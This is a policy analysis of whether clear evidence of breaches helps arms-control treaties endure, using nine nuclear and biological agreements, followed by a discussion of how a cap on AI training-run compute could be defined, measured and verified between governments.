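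Coe and Vaynman find that if access showed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitored state could allow more access until the other side was satisfied. But inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may also learn where the state's army is weak. In some cases, any access that would remove enough doubt would also be too dangerous to allow, so the two states make no deal.

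Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance to inspections as a sign that he was still hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq's secrecy had caused a false alarm, but its earlier concealment of real programmes had made the suspicion reasonable.

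The same difficulty stopped governments from limiting armies and air forces between the world wars. France wanted inspections because it feared German rearmament. Britain resisted partly because inspections would have exposed its low stocks of war material, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspectors learn. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At the one Soviet missile factory they monitored continuously, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

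Coe and Vaynman's basic model allows monitors to miss cheating but never to raise a false alarm. They note that a modest false-alarm rate would not change their main results, but a higher one would make deals harder to sustain because an honest state might still be punished.

Their theory also implies that a comparison of signed treaties may understate how much clear evidence matters. Governments sign agreements mainly when they can monitor them well enough without giving away too many secrets, so the limits with the most doubtful evidence tend never to become treaties.

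## Whether clear violations explain which treaties lasted

If clear evidence helps agreements last, those whose breaches are easiest to prove should have lasted longest. The table lists nine agreements as a rough check. The fourth column gives the number of years between the accuser's first known suspicion and its first formal public charge. For the comprehensive test ban, the count starts at the alleged test because the US government has not said when it first became suspicious.

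| Agreement | Form of rule | Clearest alleged breach | Years from suspicion to public charge | Response | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes or no, events | Radioactive leaks across borders | 20 (1965 to 1985) | Mostly private complaints | In force |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Quantity, events | Soviet tests thought to exceed 150 kilotons | 8 (1976 to 1984) | Joint measurement | In force since 1990 |
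| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Yes or no, events | Alleged small Chinese test | 5 to 6 (2020 to 2026) | US threat to resume testing | Never in force |
| Worldwide testing halt, since 1996 | Yes or no, events, voluntary | North Korea's six tests | None, since it announced them | Sanctions | Major powers still observe it |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Quantity, stock, with rules on where radars could stand | Krasnoyarsk radar | Under 1 (1983 to 1984) | Pressure until Moscow gave the radar up | Ended 2002, for other reasons |
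| SALT II, 1979 | Quantity, stock, with a limit on new types | A second new Soviet missile | 1 (1983 to 1984) | US stopped observing the limits | Abandoned 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes or no, stock | 9M729 missile | 6 (2008 to 2014) | Talks, sanctions, US withdrawal | Ended 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Quantity, stock | Russia's refusal of inspections | Under 1 (2022 to 2023) | US withheld its own data | Expired 2026, on schedule |
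| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes or no, stock | Secret Soviet programme | 5 (1979 to 1984) | Mostly private pressure | In force |

The delay before an accusation has little to do with how the agreements fared. The 1963 treaty survived a 20-year delay, while SALT II ended two years after a prompt accusation. The individual cases are more informative, especially the three in which the clarity of the breach does not explain the treaty's fate.

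### Radioactive leaks under the 1963 ban

FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* reproduces the 1963 treaty's text, which bans debris from crossing borders but sets no minimum amount. Instruments can detect traces of fresh fission products thousands of kilometres away, so almost any large leak near a border could count as a breach.

The first serious case came within 18 months. In January 1965 the Soviet Union used a nuclear explosion to dig a reservoir in Kazakhstan, and some of the debris drifted over Japan. The US government asked for an explanation. The Soviet government answered that too little debris had escaped to matter, and the US government did not pursue it further.

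The worst American leak came from a test called Baneberry, in Nevada on 18 December 1970. The explosion tore open a fissure about 100 metres long, and radioactive dust rose some 2,400 metres. Hundreds of workers had to leave the site, and 86 of them needed decontamination. Canada soon detected increased radioactivity in its air. According to a State Department record, a Canadian minister said Nevada was probably the source, because the material was fresh, but that the readings did not prove it. The Soviet Union complained orally on 6 January 1971, but did not claim to have detected any debris itself.

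Neither superpower wanted a public argument about such leaks. A State Department paper in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise them. Publicity would have encouraged opposition to all nuclear testing, which worried Washington more than Moscow. The same collection shows that the Pentagon may also have broken the treaty by running a programme to observe French atmospheric tests over the Pacific. State Department officials objected that this amounted to taking part in the tests, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled them.

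The Reagan administration was less discreet. In 1985 it began formally accusing the Soviet Union of violations, and in March 1987 it announced that a Soviet test the previous month had violated the treaty by leaking debris abroad. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Soviet N-test attacked*, it would not say where the debris had landed or how much there was, because that would reveal how it had gathered the intelligence. Even then, neither country considered leaving the treaty.

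These breaches were easy to detect and usually easy to attribute, and the rule plainly covered them. The treaty survived because the leaks brought no military advantage and both governments were responsible for some. Complaints and bad publicity still had some effect, since the United States stopped testing for about six months after Baneberry while it worked out how to contain explosions better. If each side had treated every detected leak as grounds for withdrawal, the treaty might not have reached its tenth year.

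### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on a country's edge, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could help direct missile defences. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. It was almost certainly the unnamed radar that SIPRI used in 1985 as an example of doubtful conduct.

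The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 and dropped the qualification a year later. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. It also complained about new American radars in Greenland and England, which were not on the edge of the United States. Washington replied that these were upgrades of old radars.

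In September 1987 Moscow let three American congressmen walk around the unfinished radar building. They said it did not yet violate the treaty, but the administration disagreed. Construction stopped soon afterwards. The United States then made the radar an obstacle to a treaty on long-range weapons, and in September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed unconditionally to demolish it. The following month the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been an open violation. According to later Russian accounts, the military wanted it for early warning, as the Americans suspected, and put it in the wrong place because building in the far north would have cost much more.

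Clear evidence helped here. The Soviet Union could not hide or move a building of that size, so the evidence for the complaint stayed visible, and American satellites could watch the demolition as easily as they had watched the construction. But the radar was just as visible in 1985, when Moscow refused to give way. By 1989 the Soviet leadership had changed, and it wanted an agreement on long-range weapons more than it wanted the radar.

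The ABM Treaty lasted nearly 13 years after Shevardnadze's admission. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave because he wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. He did not accuse Russia of a breach. Better monitoring would not have saved the treaty, because the United States had decided to build defences that the treaty banned.

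### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union, one of its founders, began to expand its research on such weapons at about the time it signed, under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

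In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly asked about the outbreak in 1980, but many Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, because livestock do spread anthrax. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, also disputed an American charge that the Soviet Union and its allies were spreading toxins in South-East Asia as "yellow rain". He argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings. In 1985 SIPRI listed yellow rain as a strong candidate for a false alarm. The charge probably was a false alarm, and it made the accurate accusation about Sverdlovsk easier to dismiss.

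Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and gave the British and American governments a witness. They confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they were negotiating with him over Germany and large cuts in weapons and did not want to weaken him at home. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Meselson then took a team of researchers to Sverdlovsk. They mapped where the victims had been and found that, on a single day, most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They published the result in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak.

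The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force and has more than 180 members, so it has survived legally. But durability here means that the parties keep to the limit, and by that standard the convention failed with the Soviet Union from the start. This supports half of the argument for clear evidence, because a government that thought it could deny everything cheated on an enormous scale. It does not support the other half, because the other members stayed in after the cheating was exposed. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and Soviet cheating gave it no reason to want them back.

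SIPRI argued in 1985 that the more a violation mattered militarily, the harder it would be to hide. It dismissed as absurd an American scenario in which the Soviet Union hid 500 missiles, each with several warheads, in ordinary-looking industrial buildings, and said its rule should stand until somebody produced a plausible counterexample. By then Biopreparat, the secret Soviet germ-weapons program, was about ten years old. Tens of thousands of people had been able to keep it secret, partly because a germ-weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory, whereas little else looks like a missile. Whether Biopreparat refutes SIPRI's rule depends on how useful germ weapons would have been in a war, which is still uncertain.

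### How SALT II ended

The United States never ratified SALT II, because President Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan campaigned against it as "fatally flawed", but as president he observed its limits for more than five years. In 1985 he gave up an old missile submarine to make room under the limits for a new one.

The main Soviet breach concerned the SS-25, a mobile missile. The treaty allowed each side to introduce one new type of land-based long-range missile, and the Soviet Union had already named the SS-24 as its one. The Soviet Union said the SS-25 was only a modernised SS-13. Modernisation was allowed if certain measurements, including the weight the missile could carry, changed by no more than 5 per cent. American analysts would normally have estimated that weight from telemetry, but SIPRI cites press reports that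 the Soviet Union had encrypted all the data from some SS-25 tests. The encryption hid one of the measurements needed to judge whether the missile was legal.

Moscow later reported figures of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25 under START I. The two treaties defined the weight slightly differently, but a 67 per cent difference is hard to reconcile with a 5 per cent allowance, so the American accusation was probably right.

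In May 1986 Reagan announced that SALT II would no longer guide American decisions. On 28 November the Air Force put into service its 131st bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles, putting the United States over one of the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union said it would keep observing the limits for the time being.

This is the best example of a disputed breach ending an agreement, though there are reasons to think it would have ended anyway. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if it had been in force. Reagan had never liked it, and his government wanted the extra bombers. SIPRI observed that mid-level intelligence officials filter the evidence they pass up, and tend to do so in line with the views of those at the top. In the 1970s they screened out ambiguous signs of Soviet cheating, while under Reagan they gave the same sort of evidence the worst interpretation.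 A different president might have responded to the SS-25 with a complaint to the joint commission.

### Russia's missile or China's?

The INF Treaty also ended after an accusation that Russia denied. But the US government had no doubt that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the treaty, and the uncertainty was mainly a problem for its allies and the public. If anything, that uncertainty delayed the treaty's end, because the allies were reluctant to give it up over evidence they could not show their voters.

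The rival explanation for the American withdrawal is that China had never joined the treaty and could build any number of missiles in the forbidden ranges. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's missiles would have broken the treaty if China had been a party. In 2011, three years before the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation, the former American official John Bolton had argued that the United States should leave unless others joined.

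For a while the Trump administration acted as if its main concern was the Russian breach. In December 2017 it announced that it would respond with diplomacy, research on a new missile and economic measures against the companies that made the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service, the research and economic measures would stop if Russia returned to compliance. A senior official, Thomas Shannon, called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability". Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018, and six months later Trump announced the withdrawal.

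By then, China had been building these missiles for two decades and the United States had been complaining about Russia's for five years, but the people in charge in Washington had changed. Russia's breach gave them a justification that NATO could endorse, and the European allies would probably not have supported a withdrawal based on China alone. China gave the administration a reason to want such missiles again even if Russia had scrapped every 9M729. The day after the treaty ended in 2019, the defence secretary was already talking about putting missiles in Asia, which fits this reading.

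Stronger public proof therefore probably would not have saved the treaty. It might even have ended the treaty sooner by winning over the Europeans earlier.

### The strongest case for clarity

The halt in nuclear testing offers better support. From 1945 to 1996, governments set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions. China carried out its last known test in July 1996. As far as anyone knows, China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France have not since set off an explosion large enough for the Vienna organisation's network to identify. Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea have carried out tests of that size since then.

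Tests below that size are disputed. The United States accuses China and Russia of very small tests, but no outside body has confirmed the accusations. The same treaty, signed by the same governments, forbids both large and small tests, so differences in law or politics cannot explain why all the allegations are about small ones.

It is also unlikely that the major powers have avoided large tests because such tests would be useless. Liang summarises a 2012 US National Academies of Sciences assessment of what a state could learn from tests of different sizes. Explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with crude, low-yield devices. Explosions between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help designers pursue better compact weapons and confirm that they worked. A state that cared only about what it could learn would therefore find the larger tests more tempting.

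However, disputes would cluster among small tests even if nobody had ever cheated, because a large test would be undeniable. Unless some of the alleged small tests were real, which nobody has proved, the pattern is not good evidence that clarity deters large ones. If none was real, the same governments have also refrained from tests they could probably have hidden, so something other than fear of detection must be restraining them.

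Clear evidence may matter more as reassurance. No major power wants to be the only one that has stopped testing. Each can see that the others have set off no large explosions, so each can keep holding off, even without a treaty in force.

Small tests weaken that reassurance. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, and a few days later he said that Russia and China were testing in secret. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin nevertheless told his officials on 5 November to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. Disputed evidence about explosions of a few hundred tonnes could therefore help end a halt in testing that has prevented much larger ones.

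Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said on 9 October 2026 that no state was openly violating the comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. The campaigning doctors' group IPPNW goes further in *30 years later* (2026), which describes every signatory as compliant, although the United States had accused China of a violation seven months earlier. The American blast in Nevada on 30 September did not break the halt in nuclear testing, because it used chemical explosives.

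Kommersant reported in September that 179 countries had ratified the treaty but that American policy had put the voluntary halt in question. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that Washington also wanted Americans and Chinese to visit each other's nuclear sites. Such visits might calm the dispute. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were in Namibia rehearsing the inspections that the treaty would allow if it took effect. Robert Floyd, the head of the Vienna organisation, told Kommersant that one team played the inspectors, others played the country under inspection, and some played the governments that had requested the inspection.

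### Other reasons a limit might last

The major powers may have stopped testing nuclear weapons because they found another way to maintain them. In 1993 the US Congress and President Clinton set up a programme to maintain warheads through experiments and computer simulation. When the Senate debated the comprehensive test ban in 1999, the government was promising to spend $45 billion on the programme over ten years. Three former senior officials, including Henry Kissinger, doubted that the programme was mature enough to replace testing. But by 2008, 12 annual reviews had found the existing weapons safe and reliable, according to the Congressional Research Service.

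A substitute also helped the 1963 treaty. The American military chiefs made their support conditional on an aggressive programme of underground tests, so the treaty moved testing underground without ending it. Governments find it much easier to keep a promise if they can get most of what they want another way.

The halt also has an advantage in American politics. The Congressional Research Service noted that hardly anyone in the United States considers it the best policy. Supporters of a treaty prefer it to a return to testing, and opponents prefer it to a treaty. As both sides' second choice, it can last a long time, as long as neither side wins outright.

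Public opinion has also discouraged nuclear testing. Fear of fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty, and Kimball expects substantial opposition from the public and Congress if Trump tries to resume testing. The United States also has a reason to hold back because it has run more tests than any other country. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported the view that other countries would follow an American test with their own and catch up on nuclear knowledge. China has tested far less than the United States, so it would probably learn more from a new round.

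None of these explanations depends on detection. They explain less well why China conducts no large tests, since it had the most to learn from them and the least data to put into a simulation. The certainty that it would be caught, and would give the United States an excuse to test too, may have mattered more to China.

Changes of government explain much of what happened to the ceilings. The United States abandoned three of them, SALT II, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty, each under a president who doubted the value of what an earlier administration had negotiated. Reagan's government disliked SALT II but negotiated the INF Treaty, which imposed far more intrusive inspections, so it was not simply opposed to arms control. New START remained in force until its expiry date in 2026, despite Russia's clear refusal of inspections, but there was no agreement to replace it.

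### Too few cases, and not a random sample

Nine agreements are too few for a statistical test to show much. In four of them, the clearest breach was hard to dispute: the leaks, the Krasnoyarsk radar, North Korea's tests and Russia's refusal of inspections. None of the four ended because of that breach. In the other five, the evidence was disputed or hidden, and two of those agreements, SALT II and the INF Treaty, ended within about five years of the accusation.

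That looks like support for clarity. But if the two endings had fallen on the nine agreements at random, the chance that both would land among the five is

5/9 × 4/8 ≈ 28 per cent

The sorting is also debatable. Moscow disputed the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years, and counting that case as disputed raises the chance to 42 per cent. If the 9M729 counts as clear because American intelligence was sure about it, each group has one treaty that ended, and the pattern disappears.

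Larger studies of why states leave agreements have not settled whether clear violations explain which treaties lasted. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, so withdrawal is a normal event. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) examined withdrawals from several hundred international organisations and found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences diverged from those of other members or when an important member had already left. Neither study graded the evidence for alleged breaches, and most of their cases did not involve weapons.

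The nine agreements are not a fair sample of possible limits either. Coe and Vaynman argue that limits tend not to become treaties when violations would be easiest to deny. If they are right, those failures are missing from the table, which makes clear evidence look less important than it is. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only one of the nine that governments signed without any real means of checking compliance, and it had the worst known cheating.

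Another kind of selection works the other way. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. If governments accept strict, easily monitored rules mainly when they have no wish to break them, such rules will last for reasons unrelated to the monitoring.

The halt in nuclear testing is the best evidence that treaties last longer when violations are clear, but that evidence is limited because the comprehensive test ban has never entered into force. Nobody has used its inspections or formally left it, and no government has had to decide how to punish a member that broke it. The major powers have refrained from testing for 30 years, though any of them could have resumed without withdrawing from a treaty in force.

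## Would breaking a cap on training runs be clear?

Each major nuclear power can see that the others have set off no large nuclear explosions, which has probably helped them all refrain from testing. A cap on AI training runs would also forbid a kind of event, but nothing in a training run corresponds to the explosion. When a run passes the permitted number of FLOP, the chips keep doing the same work and draw no extra power, and the building looks the same. The run breaks the cap because the computation it has used over weeks adds up to more than the limit, and no sensor outside the building can measure that total.

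Permitted work can also look like forbidden work. A data centre uses a lot of electricity whether it is training one large model, training fifty small ones or running finished models for customers (inference). In a year, 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per run, their owner could legally use all of that computation for about 130 runs just below the cap, or exceed the cap more than a hundredfold with a single run.

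Daley nevertheless thinks it makes sense to monitor training for now. He calls a large run a "reasonably visible industrial event", because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. A run of several weeks gives other governments time to ask questions, unlike a nuclear test, which is over before anyone detects it.

He doubts, though, that detecting a training run is enough to tell whether it stayed below a threshold. Monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they were used and what they were computing. That information could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power and which sites support its armed forces.

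NIPP (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that Washington and Beijing both make a "category error" in treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over the inputs: computing power, chip factories and skilled people. This is a good argument against trying to count dangerous models, but a weaker one against a limit on FLOP, because computing power is one of the inputs NIPP lists and engineers can measure it.

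### From chips to FLOP

The size of a run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their utilisation (the share of that speed they achieve) and the running time. Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and utilisation is 40 per cent, then 10,000 of them perform

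10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

At that speed they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A thousand H100s reach 10²⁴ in the same time.

The company knows all four numbers. Suppose an outside monitor has worked out from photographs and electricity use that a building holds 10,000 H100s, but doesn't know their utilisation or how many days they spent on one model. The monitor's estimate could be anywhere in this table:

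| Utilisation | 15 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 60% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

The highest estimate is 12 times the lowest. Under a cap of 10²⁵, training in the same building could have used anywhere from a quarter of the limit to three times the limit. That range is wider than the factor of two that kept Washington and Moscow arguing over Soviet yields. Electricity readings could narrow the range somewhat, because chips draw more power when they work harder, but they don't show which model was being trained on which days.

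The number format matters too, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, calculates that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP with 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, the same chips would need 18 days.

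### Proposed caps

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limiting AI by international agreement or for verifying such limits. Four specify a maximum size for a training run. Scher and colleagues would set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues would set it at 10²⁷, as would Anthony Aguirre. The last two columns of the table show what it would take to break each cap in 100 days, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and about one kilowatt per chip.

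| Proposal | Runs banned above | Reporting or licensing above | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None listed | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 290 MW |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably pick out data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, and may miss smaller ones. To break the highest cap in 100 days, a company would need an installation that draws 29 times as much power. The chips needed to break the lowest cap would fit into three shipping containers and use no more electricity than many ordinary businesses. A breach would therefore be easier to hide under a stricter cap.

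The two proposals with the highest cap also limit processing speed. Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre sets it at 10²⁰. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, a system would need about three years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP at the lower limit and about 116 days at the higher one. Speed depends on the hardware, so inspectors could check it on any day instead of reconstructing what the machines had done over several months.

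Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model. By mid-2025, companies had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap would forbid runs of a size that had become fairly common. The draft also cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same models out of reach, governments would have to lower a cap of 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ in about two years, and a breach would then need only a tenth as many chips. The draft would restrict AI research to slow these improvements.

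Daley also points out that developers can make a model more capable without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A country might therefore gain the abilities the cap was meant to prevent without breaking it, and its rivals would have no violation to allege.

### What counts as one run

Before anyone can accuse a company of exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP, the parties have to agree on which operations to add up. Imagine a company that builds a model as follows:

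| Activity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Using another model to write private training material ("synthetic data") | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Post-training, which refines the model's behaviour and skills | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training a separate model that scores its answers | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Experiments to find better training methods | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Pre-training alone comes to 7 × 10²⁴, which is within the cap. Adding the synthetic data and post-training brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, and including everything in the table brings it to 1.5 × 10²⁵. The company could therefore publish every figure and still dispute that it broke the cap.

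The European Union has already had to decide which computing counts toward the 10²⁵ threshold in its AI Act. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pre-training, post-training and generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100.

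Under those rules, the imaginary company's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. The company may leave out the scoring model and the experiments, because the Commission excludes auxiliary models and research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. The Commission also excludes tests of a finished model. Computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count either, since a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

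Another exclusion concerns distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate an existing one. The computing that went into the existing model does not count towards the new one. This may be reasonable for a law that imposes paperwork and safety duties, but in a treaty it would let developers build a model whose ability comes largely from computing counted only towards another model.

Companies can also build a model in stages or combine several. When a developer merges the parameters of several models, the Commission adds up the computing that produced them all. Under its separate test for later changes, another company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original model took, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If three companies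 in turn each added 30 per cent of the original computing, the total would reach 1.9 times the original amount without any of them exceeding that threshold.

Scher and colleagues propose a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. The cap would also cover further training of models that predate the treaty, since many are already public and nobody can recall them. Their definitions contain no rule for adding up successive rounds of post-training. But inspectors would have to approve each round above 10²² FLOP, so they could refuse one that took the total too high.

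If a training run is split between sites, no single site's records show its full size. If five data centres each perform 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same model, none of them exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, but the whole run does, at 1.5 × 10²⁵. The treaty must also settle who is responsible if the company is in one country and the chips are in another. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each government to prevent forbidden runs by anyone within its jurisdiction, which could make two governments answerable for the same run.

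### The permitted error

The European Commission lets developers estimate their total in either of two ways. They can multiply the four hardware numbers, or they can count operations from the design of the model. For many large language models, the second method comes down to

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

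This method gives outsiders only a partial check on models that companies release in full, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters but not the tokens it was trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters would comply with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP if it had trained on 15 trillion tokens (9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and break it with 20 trillion (1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP). The formula also doesn't suit every design. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses how hard it is to estimate the total for more complex models, and the need for standard methods.

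With either method, the Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵. The developer is clearly under 10²⁵ only if it reports less than 7.7 × 10²⁴, and clearly over only if it reports more than 1.43 × 10²⁵. Between those figures, a developer that reports honestly could be either complying or in breach. The margin is about the same as for the cables beside Soviet and American bombs, but it applies to a company with full access to its own machines, and a foreign intelligence agency's estimate would be much less accurate.

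A treaty could require greater accuracy, since a company that logs every operation during training should know its total to within a few per cent. The Commission allows its margin partly because developers have to make some estimates before a run ends.

The European Union can tolerate this uncertainty because it does not forbid runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines guide enforcement but are not legally binding (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect their duties, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The threshold may change, because the Commission listed a review of it among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission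 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). No one would have comparable legal power over the governments of the United States and China, so they would need to agree on records that each could check.

### Declaring runs in advance

Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would each allow monitoring and declare training runs above a certain size before starting them. They could train models as large as they liked. He chose this example because governments that won't accept a limit might still want to avoid being surprised.

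The draft by Scher and colleagues combines declarations with a cap. A government would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could ask for copies of the partly trained model during the run, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause if those copies showed worrying abilities.

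The wide gap between the reporting line and the cap would make many breaches easier to prove. Suppose an agency discovers an undeclared training run and estimates that it used about 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of three or four. The agency can't tell whether the run broke the cap, but it can be confident that the government should have declared it, because even the lowest plausible figure is more than 20 times the reporting line. Similarly, an unlisted missile would have been evidence of a breach under New START.

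The reporting duty also applies earlier in a run. A thousand H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁴ after 29 days, which leaves four weeks to intervene. Daley warns that a system that discovers a run only after the model exists "provides information, not a warning". Early detection matters more for AI models than for missiles, because a finished model is a file that people can copy.

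Exceptions would weaken this advantage. The draft allows the technical body to permit runs above the cap for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Inspectors would then have to judge a model's purpose as well as the size of its training run. In a talk about the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

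### Checking a declaration

Inspectors can test a company's declaration by repeating part of the training. In a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters during training, and the company would log the data and settings it used between snapshots. Inspectors would later load a snapshot of their choice, repeat the logged training that followed it on machines they trusted, and check whether they arrived at the next snapshot.

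Inspectors could repeat a random sample of the run instead of all of it. Suppose a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is divided into 1,000 equal stretches and the inspectors choose 30 at random. If a tenth of the log is false, they have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false stretch. If only 1 per cent is false, the chance is 26 per cent. As with New START's warhead inspections, the method catches large-scale cheating much better than small discrepancies. Repeating the 30 stretches would take 1,000 H100s about nine days.

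The results would rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and different machines may add the same numbers in a different order. Inspectors would have to accept small differences, and engineers would have to show that a company could not exploit this tolerance.

Repeating declared work also does not reveal work the company left out. Inspectors would have to account for the rest of the chips' time. If 10,000 H100s could have performed 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and the company declares a run of 6 × 10²⁴, it has to explain what happened to the remaining 4 × 10²⁴. It might say the chips were idle or being used to answer customers' questions, and inspectors would need records of that too. Even complete records would cover only the chips inspectors knew about.

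### How ready the methods are

None of these methods is ready for use between hostile governments. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a combination of inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, monitoring devices on the chips and repeated work could keep known sites under control. They add that engineers have yet to settle the details, and that it is still unclear whether such methods can cover every kind of chip. If the methods left too much doubt, inspectors could shut a site down, but that would also stop its permitted work.

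Scher and colleagues want inspectors at the sites from the start because today's chips have limited security. They cite a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop devices on the chips that could withstand a capable government's secret attempts to cheat. As of November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

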